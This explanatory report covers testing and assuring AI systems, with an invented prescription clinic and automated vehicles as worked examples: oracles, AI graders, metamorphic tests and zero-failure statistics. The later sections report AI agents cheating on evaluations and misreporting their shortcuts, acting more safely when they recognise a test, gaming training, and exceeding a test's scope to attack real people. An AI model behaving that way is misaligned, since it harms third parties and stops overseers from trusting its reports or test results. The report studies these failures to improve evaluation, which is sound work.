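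For example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². During the response time it covers 10 m at its original speed, plus 0.375 m from accelerating. It is then moving at 21.5 m/s and needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the safe distance is 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m. This is slightly more than the two-second gap recommended to British drivers, which is 40 m at this speed.

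The arithmetic is exact, but someone has to choose the inputs. If the rear car could also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the distance would fall to about 14 m. If a wet road limited the rear car to 3 m/s² and the front car's braking stayed the same, the distance would rise to 62 m. A developer who wants cars to flow smoothly through heavy traffic has a reason to prefer optimistic values, and the formula cannot show that they are wrong.

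Even when the values are right, the rule omits a good deal. The front car could hit a stationary lorry and stop in much less than 25 m. The rear car has to know both cars' speeds and the distance between the cars, and it may get that information from a learned component that makes errors. A third car can pull into the gap and leave less than the safe distance through no fault of the car behind. RSS has further rules for cutting in, sideways distance, right of way and places with a restricted view. But a car that obeys all of them can still be in a collision that someone else causes, because the rules aim only to keep the car from being at fault.

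The clinic can write a formal rule against stockpiling, the hazard of a patient holding enough of a medicine for a dangerous overdose. Under this rule, the software estimates how many tablets a patient has left by taking the number dispensed and subtracting the daily dose for each day since. It refers the request if more than a week's supply remains. A computer can check this on every request before a prescription goes out. But a patient prescribed two tablets a day might collect 56 every 28 days and take only one a day. The software would estimate that he runs out each time, but he would have 28 spare tablets after the first period and 168 after the sixth, even though every request satisfied the rule.

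### Building a learned component with AMLAS

Most of the clinic's intended behaviour can't be written as formulas, so it has to be learned through training. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is SACE's companion guide for learned components. Paterson and colleagues describe its six stages and apply them to a component that detects stop signs. Developers collect evidence for the safety case at every stage and return to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a problem in it.

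The first stage, scoping, determines how much of the system's safety depends on the component. For the stop-sign detector, engineers start with the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that they would accept, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They account for how many signs a car passes in that distance, how many video frames it captures of each one, and how much room it needs to brake comfortably. From this they derive a requirement to detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames taken within 80 m. The detector must also keep false detections below 1% of frames and locate each sign to within 1.2 m of its true position.

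Even this careful example has the semantic gap. If the detector has to find each sign in 95% of the frames where it appears, the car will almost never miss a sign completely. But an engineer could also read the requirement as 95% of frames pooled across all signs. A detector could then miss 1 sign in 20 completely, perhaps every sign with a branch across it, and still comply.

The clinic does its scoping by dividing up its limit of fewer than 20 dangerous approvals a year. In this invented division, the managers allow 8 where the AI system has the relevant facts and misjudges them, 7 where the facts never reach it, and 4 where a pharmacist wrongly approves a referred request. Suppose 2,000 dangerous requests a year arrive with the relevant facts. The AI system may approve at most 8 of them, so it must refer at least 99.6%. This percentage depends on the estimate of 2,000. If there were twice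 as many such requests, the AI system could refer 99.6% of them and still approve 16.

In the second stage, engineers translate the component's requirements into quantities they can measure on a model. Some concern performance and others robustness, which is how well the model copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. Paterson and colleagues convert their three stop-sign requirements into a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and misplaced ones. The detector must meet that minimum in varying rain, fog, glare and light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. The score measures position by the overlap between two boxes in an image, so the engineers also have to show how the overlap relates to 1.2 m on the road. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single figure can rarely define safe performance. Their own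 example has this weakness, since a low rate of false detections might offset too many missed signs in the score.

The clinic would do better to require that the AI system refer at least 99.6% of the dangerous requests and no more than 15% of the safe ones. The system must meet both limits for patients over 80, for patients on ten or more medicines, and when the notes are full of abbreviations or a blood result is missing. The clinic can validate these requirements by having experts review them, or by simulating a process that meets them and looking at what happens to the patients.

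The third stage deals with data, which Paterson and colleagues treat as an encoding of the requirements. They ask for the data to have four properties, illustrated here with invented requirements for the clinic.

| Property | Meaning | Requirement for the prescription process |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data represent what the component will meet in operation. | Every example is a request to one of the group's clinics since the last major change in prescribing guidance, in the format that the AI system will receive. |
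| Completeness | The data cover the conditions in which the component must work. | The examples cover each of the 60 permitted medicines in three age bands and at three levels of kidney function, with and without a recent hospital stay, and with and without a missing blood result. |
| Accuracy | Errors in collecting, processing and labelling the data stay within stated limits. | Two pharmacists with the full record label each request separately, and a third decides where they differ. The clinic records how often they differ. |
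| Balance | Each class has enough examples. | Each permitted medicine has at least 200 dangerous requests, as well as safe ones. |

Balance is necessary because dangerous requests are rare. If they make up 1% of the data, a model that approves everything is right 99% of the time. But 200 dangerous requests for each of 60 medicines comes to 12,000. At about 2,000 a year, the clinic would need six years to collect them, even if they were spread evenly across the medicines. Guidance would change in that time, so the older examples would fail the relevance requirement. The clinic could borrow records from other groups or invent realistic ones, but it would then have to argue that they resemble its own.

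The stop-sign developers had similar trouble. Their images came from Germany, so they had to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. They merged several wildlife warning signs into one class because the signs were too rare, and added synthetic images of heavy rain because they had too few real ones. Each change brought the data closer to meeting one requirement but gave the developers something else to justify. For example, after the merger, the model can no longer tell deer warnings from toad warnings.

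Covering every combination of conditions quickly becomes a lot of work. The clinic's short list of conditions produces 2,160 combinations, and the conditions for the stop-sign detector produce 1,728. Some combinations will be impossible and others will hardly ever occur, so the clinic has to explain which it left out and why.

Accuracy and relevance also conflict in the naproxen case. Pharmacists with the full record would label that request dangerous, although it looks harmless in the file that the AI system receives. If developers train on that label, they teach the model to refer a file that contains no sign of danger. If they change the label to "approve", the data no longer reflect the clinic's definition of a dangerous approval. The clinic could keep the label but note that the file does not show the danger. Such cases would then count towards the 7 dangerous approvals that the managers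 allowed for missing facts. If there were too many, the clinic would have to give the AI system the letters, because training could not make up for their absence.

Developers divide the finished data into three sets. They use one to build the model and another to compare candidate versions. The third is for verification, and the people who collect and manage it must work independently of the developers.

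In the fourth stage, developers train the model and record the reasons for choices such as the type of model and any earlier model they started from. If several candidates meet the requirements, the developers have to justify the one they choose. For example, one might miss fewer dangerous requests while another sends fewer safe ones to the pharmacists.

The fifth stage is verification on data not used in development. Paterson and colleagues want these data to contain more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. For the clinic, such cases might be patients who have just left hospital with several changes to their medicines. The data do not need to be balanced or complete.

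In the final stage, developers put the model into the larger system and show that the system still meets its safety requirements. A model that passed verification on complete notes could fail here if the clinic's live software cut off every note after 2,000 characters.

Paterson and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for traditional learned components, such as image classifiers, and not for large language models. A clinic that trained its own classifier could follow all six stages. If it instead gave written instructions to a general-purpose language model, it would probably have no access to most of the training data and so could not check that data for the four properties. It could still scope the component, set measurable requirements, and verify the model on its own labelled requests. But the instructions would now specify much of what the model should do, and where they were incomplete, the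 model's behaviour would depend on training the clinic had never seen.

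## Designing tests and judging whether the outputs are right

The invented clinic can now test whether its AI system refers at least 99.6% of dangerous requests and no more than 15% of safe ones, as required. Calculating either figure requires deciding which requests were dangerous, and whatever makes that decision is called the test oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) describes the oracle as the difficult part of a test and the rest as usually easy to set up. Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem.

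Their example is a function that identifies leap years. If it returns "no" for 1900, a tester who knows only that leap years are divisible by 4 will report a fault in a correct program. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) describes a harder case, software that applies medical rules to data. When testers gave it randomly generated inputs, they could see whether a rule returned a pass, a fail or a warning, but had no way of knowing which it should have returned.

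An oracle can also be faulty. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system written entirely by AI, in which an AI agent relied on automatic tests to check its work. Three of the project's defects were in the tests themselves. In one case, the test runner silently skipped a test because it had no expected result for it. No oracle caught any of the three defects, and the agent found the other two only because the output contained an error message followed directly by a success message. A false pass is the most dangerous result an oracle can give, because whoever relies on it stops looking for defects.

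Testers should therefore test the oracle too. In the 83 studies Mughal and Bilal reviewed, researchers mostly judged an oracle by how closely it resembled a known one, and less often by inserting faults and counting how many it detected. The clinic could test its reviewers the second way, by mixing 50 approvals it knows are dangerous into a batch for review and counting how many the reviewers notice.

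### Known answers, experts and second programs

Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what a tester would point to if someone challenged a verdict. For a test with known answers, that would be the answer key. Keys are easy to use once they exist, but they contain mistakes. τ-bench, a widely used test of AI agents, simulates an airline's customer service. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026) cite a finding that 24 of its 50 airline tasks had errors, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. When they kept only the other 26, the agents' measured accuracy rose considerably. The agents also looked less overconfident, because correct answers they were sure of were no longer being marked wrong.

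An older version of a system can supply the answer key for a test, but comparing outputs against it shows only what has changed. Past decisions by the clinic's pharmacists would also make a poor answer key, because some of those decisions were dangerous approvals.

Where no answer key exists, testers can ask a panel of experts. The clinic already has to decide how to settle disagreements among its pharmacists. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) criticises the common assumption that each system has a single true oracle, since engineers and users may expect different things. In practice, it lets whoever made a software change decide what the right result is. That would be a poor rule for the clinic, because the developers would be judging their own work. The pharmacists should also decide each case before they see what the AI system did, or they may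 go along with it.

Another option is to run a second program on the same inputs. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong or the requirement is unclear, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes an audit that runs each test on several programs already accepted as correct and discards the test if their answers differ. Even a unanimous answer does not count as the truth in this audit, because the programs may share a defect. Mughal and Bilal rank an independently developed program above a comparison among existing ones, and put agreement among programs written by the same AI model last. For the clinic, a second program would also need its own source of data, or it would miss the same hospital letter as the first.

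### Metamorphic tests

Testers sometimes know how two outputs should be related without knowing what either should be. A metamorphic test changes an input in a way whose effect is known, then compares the outputs. Here are two for the prescription process, both run with the link to pharmacies switched off:

1. Take a naproxen request that the process approved, add apixaban to the patient's medicines list, and submit it again. The process must now refer it.
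2. Take the altered request, delete apixaban from the medicines list, and put it in a scanned hospital letter instead. The process must still refer it.

No pharmacist has to judge the original requests, so the clinic can run these tests on thousands of them. If the clinic adds apixaban to 1,000 approved naproxen requests and the process still approves 12, all 12 are failures, whether or not the original approvals were right.

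The second test would fail almost every time, because the clinic's software does not send letters to the AI system. Testers would have found the fault in the naproxen case before a patient came to harm if they had run this test on the whole process. They could not have set it up for the model alone, because the model's input has no place for a letter.

A system that referred every request would pass both tests, so the clinic still needs to measure needless referrals. The tester also has to be right about the effect of the change. Deleting a medicine from the list can make naproxen more dangerous, for example, because many patients take a second medicine to protect their stomach from it. The 12 failures don't show how often the system would give dangerous approvals in practice, since real requests may seldom resemble the altered ones.

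Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents with changes that should make no difference. They renamed and reformatted data, and reworded the instructions without altering their meaning. They also made some of the agents' tools fail. Most models performed well with the new formats and the broken tools, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. A clinic whose AI system runs on written instructions should therefore repeat its tests after even a small edit to those instructions.

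### AI models as graders

A language model can mark each output right or wrong, cheaply enough to check every decision the clinic makes. Mughal and Bilal point out that the term "AI grader" describes how the grader reaches a verdict but gives no reason to trust it. The grader might be applying the clinic's prescribing policy, or only what it learned in training.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged answers to exam questions in mathematics and biology. The score, Youden's J, is the share of right answers the grader accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A score of 1 means perfect grading, and 0 is no better than guessing. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 in mathematics and from 0.09 to 0.53 in biology.

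The graders' performance also varied with the model they were grading. On biology answers, Gemma 4 scored 0.18 when it graded one model and 0.53 when it graded another. Fiedler cites a 2025 benchmark in which graders' accuracy ranged from close to chance to about 80%. Stronger graders would probably do better, but exam questions differ from prescriptions, so the clinic has to test its own grader against its pharmacists' judgments.

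Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to do this with a hand-checked sample. Suppose the clinic wants to know what share of its referrals were needless. A grader reads 5,000 referrals and marks 40% of them needless. Pharmacists then label referrals by hand until they have 200 needless ones and 200 necessary ones. The grader marks 180 of the needless referrals as needless, so its detection rate is 90%. It also marks 60 of the necessary ones as needless, a false alarm rate of 30%. The corrected estimate is:

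true share = (share marked needless − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or about 17%. The grader's raw figure of 40% was more than twice the true share, mainly because the grader wrongly marked so many necessary referrals as unnecessary. Managers who believed the raw figure might have pushed the AI system to refer fewer requests, and so to approve more that were dangerous.

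By the method of Lee and colleagues, the 17% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 25%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of necessary referrals that the pharmacists checked. Grading another 50,000 referrals by machine would therefore hardly narrow the interval, but having the pharmacists check 800 necessary referrals instead of 200 would nearly halve the interval's width. Lee and colleagues recommend using a small pilot sample to find out which kind of case experts should spend more time checking.

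The denominator in the formula is Youden's J, here 0.6. With a J of 0.1, the correction would multiply any error in the other figures by ten. The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in the hand-checked sample as in the full set. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the two sets contain different proportions of right and wrong outputs, provided those error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results suggest that the rates often change when the grader moves from one model to another. In his biology comparison, reusing one model's hand-checked sample for both models gave a confident result in favour of the worse one. The clinic should therefore check a new sample by hand when it retrains its AI system, or it could replace a good version with a bad one.

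The correction is of little use for dangerous approvals because they are so rare. If the process just met its target rate of 0.01%, 20,000 approvals would contain about 2 dangerous ones. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of the safe approvals would raise about 200 false alarms. To subtract those, the clinic would need to know the false alarm rate very precisely. Checking 2,000 safe approvals by hand would give that rate only to within about 0.4 percentage points, about 40 times the target rate.

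The grader could still save the pharmacists work, because they could read the 200 or so flagged approvals instead of all 20,000 and find most of the dangerous ones. The clinic would then have to estimate how many the grader had missed, perhaps by planting dangerous approvals as before. That estimate would be reliable only if the planted cases were as hard to spot as real ones.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly used a grader to look for cheating by AI models in its cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, its staff revised the grader several times to reduce false alarms, then used examples of cheating they had found by hand to estimate how often it missed cheating. Because the grader could still miss some cases, AISI reports its figures as lower bounds.

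Hand checks can go wrong too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, an evaluator writing as peralice (2026) describes skimming some runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers used in its own code and that the grader was right. A pharmacist checking the grader should look at the patient's record before reading the AI system's reasons for its decision.

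### Choosing the cases

A reliable oracle can only judge the cases that testers give it, and different ways of choosing cases support different claims.

| Source of cases | What good results support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real requests | An estimate of how often the process fails in use | Rare dangers may not appear in the sample. |
| Designed scenarios | A claim that the process handles the listed conditions | Passing them does not reveal the overall failure rate. |
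| Simulation | Claims about situations too rare or dangerous to try for real | The simulation may differ from reality in ways that matter. |
| Adversarial search | A claim that one kind of search, with a stated effort, found no failure | Another method, or more effort, might find one. |

Developers of automated vehicles have argued for years about whether to accumulate miles on the road or test selected scenarios. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) compares this with an older debate about software testing. Road miles resemble a random sample of the operational profile, which is how often each situation occurs in use. They can therefore be used to estimate the failure rate, although demonstrating a very low rate may take millions or billions of miles. Scenarios concentrate on situations expected to be difficult, so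 they can find faults more efficiently.

Finding more faults does not necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Engineers could fix many of these with little benefit to users while missing a fault that causes a failure every five years. Random testing tends to find the faults that cause failures most often first. According to Zhao and colleagues' models, neither random testing nor testing that aims to find as many faults as possible is better in every case.

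Testers can use designed scenarios to help estimate the failure rate if they know how common each type is in real use. Suppose the clinic tests 1,000 requests from patients who recently left hospital and 1,000 from other patients, and the process makes 10 dangerous approvals in the first group and none in the second. The raw rate of 0.5% is not an estimate of the rate in real use, because recent hospital patients made half of the test requests but make only 2% of real ones. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of real requests gives 2 dangerous approvals in 10,000 requests, which is twice the target. This assumes that the test requests are typical of their groups, and the estimate is too high if the testers picked the hardest ones. It also counts the failure rate for other patients as zero, but 1,000 tests could easily miss a rare failure, and these patients make 98% of real requests.

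In adversarial search, a person or program looks for inputs that make the system fail. A program might alter a dangerous request a little at a time, keeping each change that brings the AI system closer to approving it. The search might reveal that the system approves early requests for strong painkillers whenever the patient writes "my consultant has agreed to this". This proves that the weakness exists and gives the developers something to fix. It doesn't show how many patients will write those words, although more could do so once they learn that the wording works.

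Real failures are another source of difficult cases. After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into tests. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on those tests also made the model safer in use. The clinic could build a test from every dangerous approval it discovers, starting with the naproxen case.

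### Checking a simulation against reality

Engineers can simulate a car encountering a child behind a parked van a thousand times without putting a real child at risk. The results apply to real roads only if the simulated cameras, brakes and pedestrians behave enough like real ones. To check this, engineers can repeat some scenarios on a test track and compare the outcomes. However, Zhao and colleagues found no rigorous method for measuring the remaining difference between simulation and reality, then converting it into an amount of risk.

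One way to simulate a digital process is to replay real inputs to a new system. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at its measured behaviour in use, which they obtained by running the same grader on its real conversations after release.

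Over three releases, most of the simulation's predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate of misbehaviour. Where that rate had changed by at least half, the simulation usually predicted the direction correctly. OpenAI's older tests used prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. On the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the older tests in 7. Difficult cases are good for finding failures, but this comparison suggests they are a poor guide to how often failures occur.

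The simulation was compared with a baseline that assumed rates would not change from one model to the next. Overall, it did no better than this baseline for GPT-5.4, partly because many rates had barely moved. It also greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process that had first appeared in an earlier model. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors arose because the test environment differed from the live one, for example in how the tools behaved, rather than because of the conversations. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

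The clinic can replay last year's requests through its new system, but it should use the live software, or it would miss faults such as the one that cuts off long notes. Before release, it should write down the results it expects, then compare them with those from the first months of operation. There will be too few dangerous approvals to compare, so it has to use more common events, such as referrals for each medicine and age group. If these match, the managers have some reason to trust the replay, though they can't be sure it predicts the rare failures. An error by a factor of five also matters more to the clinic than it might to a chatbot company, because a forecast of 4 dangerous approvals a year could turn out to be 20, which would miss the target.

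A replay of old requests also misses changes in people's behaviour. Once patients know that a machine decides, some may word their requests differently or ask earlier.

### Testing AI agents

Tests of AI agents need several runs of each task, because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time on the same instructions. The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k is p to the power k, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding in all of eight runs. Another measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k runs, which is almost 100% for the same agent and eight runs. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works, but not a clinic, which cannot take back its bad decisions.

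Two agents can both score about 90% when each task is run once, yet differ greatly in how consistently they repeat a success. One might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth. Its average pass^8, the chance that eight attempts at the same task all succeed, is 90%, and its owners can refer the tenth kind of task to a person. The other might have a 90% chance of success on every task. Its pass^8 is 43%, and nobody can tell in advance which attempts will fail.

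Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 26 sound airline tasks and on 165 research tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, running each task five times under the same conditions. Their measure of reliability combines consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions and how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The models dated from early 2024 to mid-2026, and over that period overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and very small on the research tasks. All the models remained inconsistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

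These results cover two sets of tasks and one agent setup for each, so they may not hold for other tasks, other setups or models released since. The researchers also had to choose how to combine their measures into one score, and they left safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% would still get a good average. The most recent models broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, and most violations were minor. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

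Testers also have to check what an agent did to reach its answer. In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, and deliberately left the agent's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the agent went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In one run it attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people use) against people who had nothing to do with the test. An oracle that checked only whether the agent had found the data would have detected none of this.

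The same incident shows the value of repeated runs. If 9 runs in 43 go wrong, a tester who makes one run has a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. After five runs, the chance is still 31%.

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. Every model that AISI checked for cheating sometimes tried a shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or probing the test software for it. Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable, because they often failed to mention the shortcut or described it as allowed. AISI also reads the records of runs by hand before it publishes a result. It believes that no successful cheating has affected its published figures, but says its methods may work less well on more capable models.

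Long tasks add to the difficulty because errors accumulate. If an agent performs each of 50 steps correctly 99% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, it completes the task about 61% of the time. A sequence of steps can also be harmful even when each step is harmless. OpenAI wants its safeguards to assess the likely outcome of a series of actions, as well as check whether each action is allowed. It also recommends that tests match the length and variety of agents' tasks in real use.

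Suppose the clinic later adds an AI agent that books overdue blood tests. The tester should compare the whole booking system before and after each run, and treat any change that the task did not require as a failure. Checking only that the patient has an appointment is not enough, because the agent might have cancelled someone else's to make room. The clinic should run these tests on a copy of the booking system, where the agent cannot message real patients.

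### When a system recognises a test

Test results are useful evidence only if the system behaves the same way in operation. A learned system may behave differently if something in its input suggests a test, such as a fictional name or an oddly convenient temptation. It might then look safer than it is. For example, peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark, the figure fell to 7%. The previous version's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the findings tentative, but testing only with the extra line would have greatly underestimated how often the model takes the shortcut without it.

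In its own safety tests, Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for signs that the model is treating the situation as a test and that this has shaped a real choice. It found evidence of both in 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and in between 32% and 36% for three other recent models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of how the choices changed, so a reader cannot tell whether the test results are too favourable or too harsh.

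Safety tests could be too harsh. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. This seems to conflict with peralice's result, though peralice's line about measuring "agent behaviour" may have told the model the test's purpose as well as that it was being tested.

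A model can also mistake reality for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model calls the setting a simulation in its reasoning.

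Testers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by using real inputs. In the ChatGPT study, models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. Checking a model's written reasoning for such signs may become less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

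A simple classifier trained on the clinic's own records would be unlikely to behave differently because it was being tested, but a system built on a general-purpose language model might. The clinic could check this with another metamorphic test, submitting the same requests twice, once unchanged and once with each patient's surname changed to "Test" and date of birth moved to 1 January of the same year. The decisions should be the same. If the AI system refers more of the dangerous requests in the altered version, the clinic cannot rely on results from any test with such obvious signs. If the decisions match, the clinic has ruled out only those two signs, and the system may still be reacting to others that appear in both versions.

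## How many tests are enough when failures are rare

Even with a sound oracle and realistic cases, the clinic has to decide when to stop testing. Its target is a rate, so its stopping rule has to connect the number of tests to a rate. Covering all 2,160 combinations of conditions on its list would not do this. As Zhao and colleagues point out in their comparison of road and scenario testing, a tester can reach 100% coverage and still not know how often the system will fail in use.

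### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the process makes a dangerous approval in a fraction p of requests. The chance that one request doesn't lead to a dangerous approval is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n independent requests does is (1 − p)^n. If p is exactly the clinic's limit of 1 in 10,000, the chance of 500 requests in a row without a dangerous approval is 95%, so a run of that length is almost no evidence that the rate is below the limit. The chance of 10,000 in a row is 37%.

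The tester picks a confidence level C, usually 95%, and makes the run long enough that a process at the limit would have a chance of only 1 − C of getting through it. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the zero-failure rule:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For the clinic, n is ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or 29,956 requests without a dangerous approval. When failures are rare, 3/p gives a quick estimate of n at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the clinic would need 46,050 such requests.

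Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that, at 95% confidence, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% if the true failure rate were above the limit. The probability that the process meets its target is different, though people often confuse the two, because it also depends on how likely the process was to meet the target before anyone tested it. If a clinic tested many processes that were all slightly too dangerous, about 1 in 20 would pass even though none met the target.

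The rule also often fails good processes. A process that makes dangerous approvals at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 requests without one. The clinic can give a good process a better chance of passing by running a longer test and allowing some failures. Passing any test in this table gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

| Dangerous approvals allowed | Requests needed | Chance of passing at half the permitted rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of the permitted rate |
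|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | about 105,100 | 57% | over 99% |
| 12 | about 194,400 | 82% | over 99% |

The longest of these tests would use almost a year's requests. Even the shortest requires checking 29,956 decisions. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to check each one against the full record, that takes about 2,500 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work.

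The clinic has to choose a test before it starts testing. Suppose it plans for 29,956 requests, finds one dangerous approval, and extends the test to 47,400. A process whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again. If the developers change the AI system in response to the dangerous approval, the count starts again from zero.

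### What the rule assumes

The calculation treats requests as independent, but patients renew the same medicines month after month. If the 29,956 requests came from about 2,500 patients who each made 12 nearly identical ones, a system that handled a patient's first request correctly would probably handle the other 11 correctly too. In the worst case, the clinic would have the equivalent of only 2,500 tests, enough to support a limit of about 1 in 830. The clinic could instead take one request from each of 29,956 patients, but that sample would underrepresent patients who make many requests, and they probably take the most medicines.

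The sample also has to represent the requests the process will handle in use. If the testers dropped every request whose full record was hard to obtain, they might remove most requests from patients who had recently been in hospital, including many of the dangerous requests.

The system and its operating conditions must stay the same throughout the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept a constant failure rate as a first approximation for some cars that developers keep updating. They reason that a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, may account for most of the car's safety and may not change when the learned parts do. However, an update also changes which failures the subsystem has to handle. When a car is thoroughly retrained or moved to another country, they treat the failure rates before and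 after as separate unknowns.

Finally, the rule assumes that the reviewers notice every dangerous approval. Suppose they notice 45 of the 50 that the clinic planted to test them. If they miss real ones equally often, they would find an average of only 0.9 failures per 10,000 requests in a process at the limit, and the clinic would need about 33,300 clean requests. If they noticed only half, it would need about 59,900.

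### Discounting for doubtful test data

*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) proposes a more general way to allow for doubts about a test. It divides an assessor's opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r passes and s failures, belief is r / (r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2), so uncertainty shrinks as tests accumulate. Herd and Burton then multiply belief and disbelief by the assessor's trust in whatever the result depends on, such as the test data, and add the amount removed to uncertainty.

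Herd and Burton tried this on a network that recognises German traffic signs. It found 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. Accounting only for the small sample, the lower end of the 95% interval was 95.6%. Allowing for errors in the network's stated confidence lowered it to 94%, and they recommend that a cautious engineer assume no more than that. They then varied their assumption about how completely the test images covered the conditions on the road. The interval widened quickly, even when they assumed coverage of 99% or more.

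A larger sample does not remove the problem. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) apply the same logic to whether a learned component meets a safety requirement. In an invented example, a component passes 9,950 of 10,000 tests (99.5%) against a requirement of 98%, and the assessor's trust in the test data is 98.5%. Herd and Burton's formulas reduce the estimate to about 98.7% and the lower end of the 95% interval to about 96%. The tests therefore fail to show that the component meets the requirement, even though its pass rate is well above 98%. The doubt about the data leaves as much uncertainty as a test with only about 130 cases, and running more tests on the same data would hardly reduce it.

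This may be too severe. The formulas treat uncertainty as if half of it would turn out to be failures, so 1.5% uncertainty adds about 0.75 percentage points to the expected failure rate. That matters little against a 98% requirement, but it is 75 times the clinic's limit, and more tests would not reduce it. Herd and Burton say researchers still need to check how well their intervals match the real statistical uncertainty. For very rare failures, the clinic would do better to measure each flaw separately, which it can do by planting cases for its reviewers.

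### Targets that testing alone cannot reach

The clinic's limit is looser than those in aviation, where engineers may want less than 1 catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to log those hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that nobody could demonstrate such rates by testing the software.

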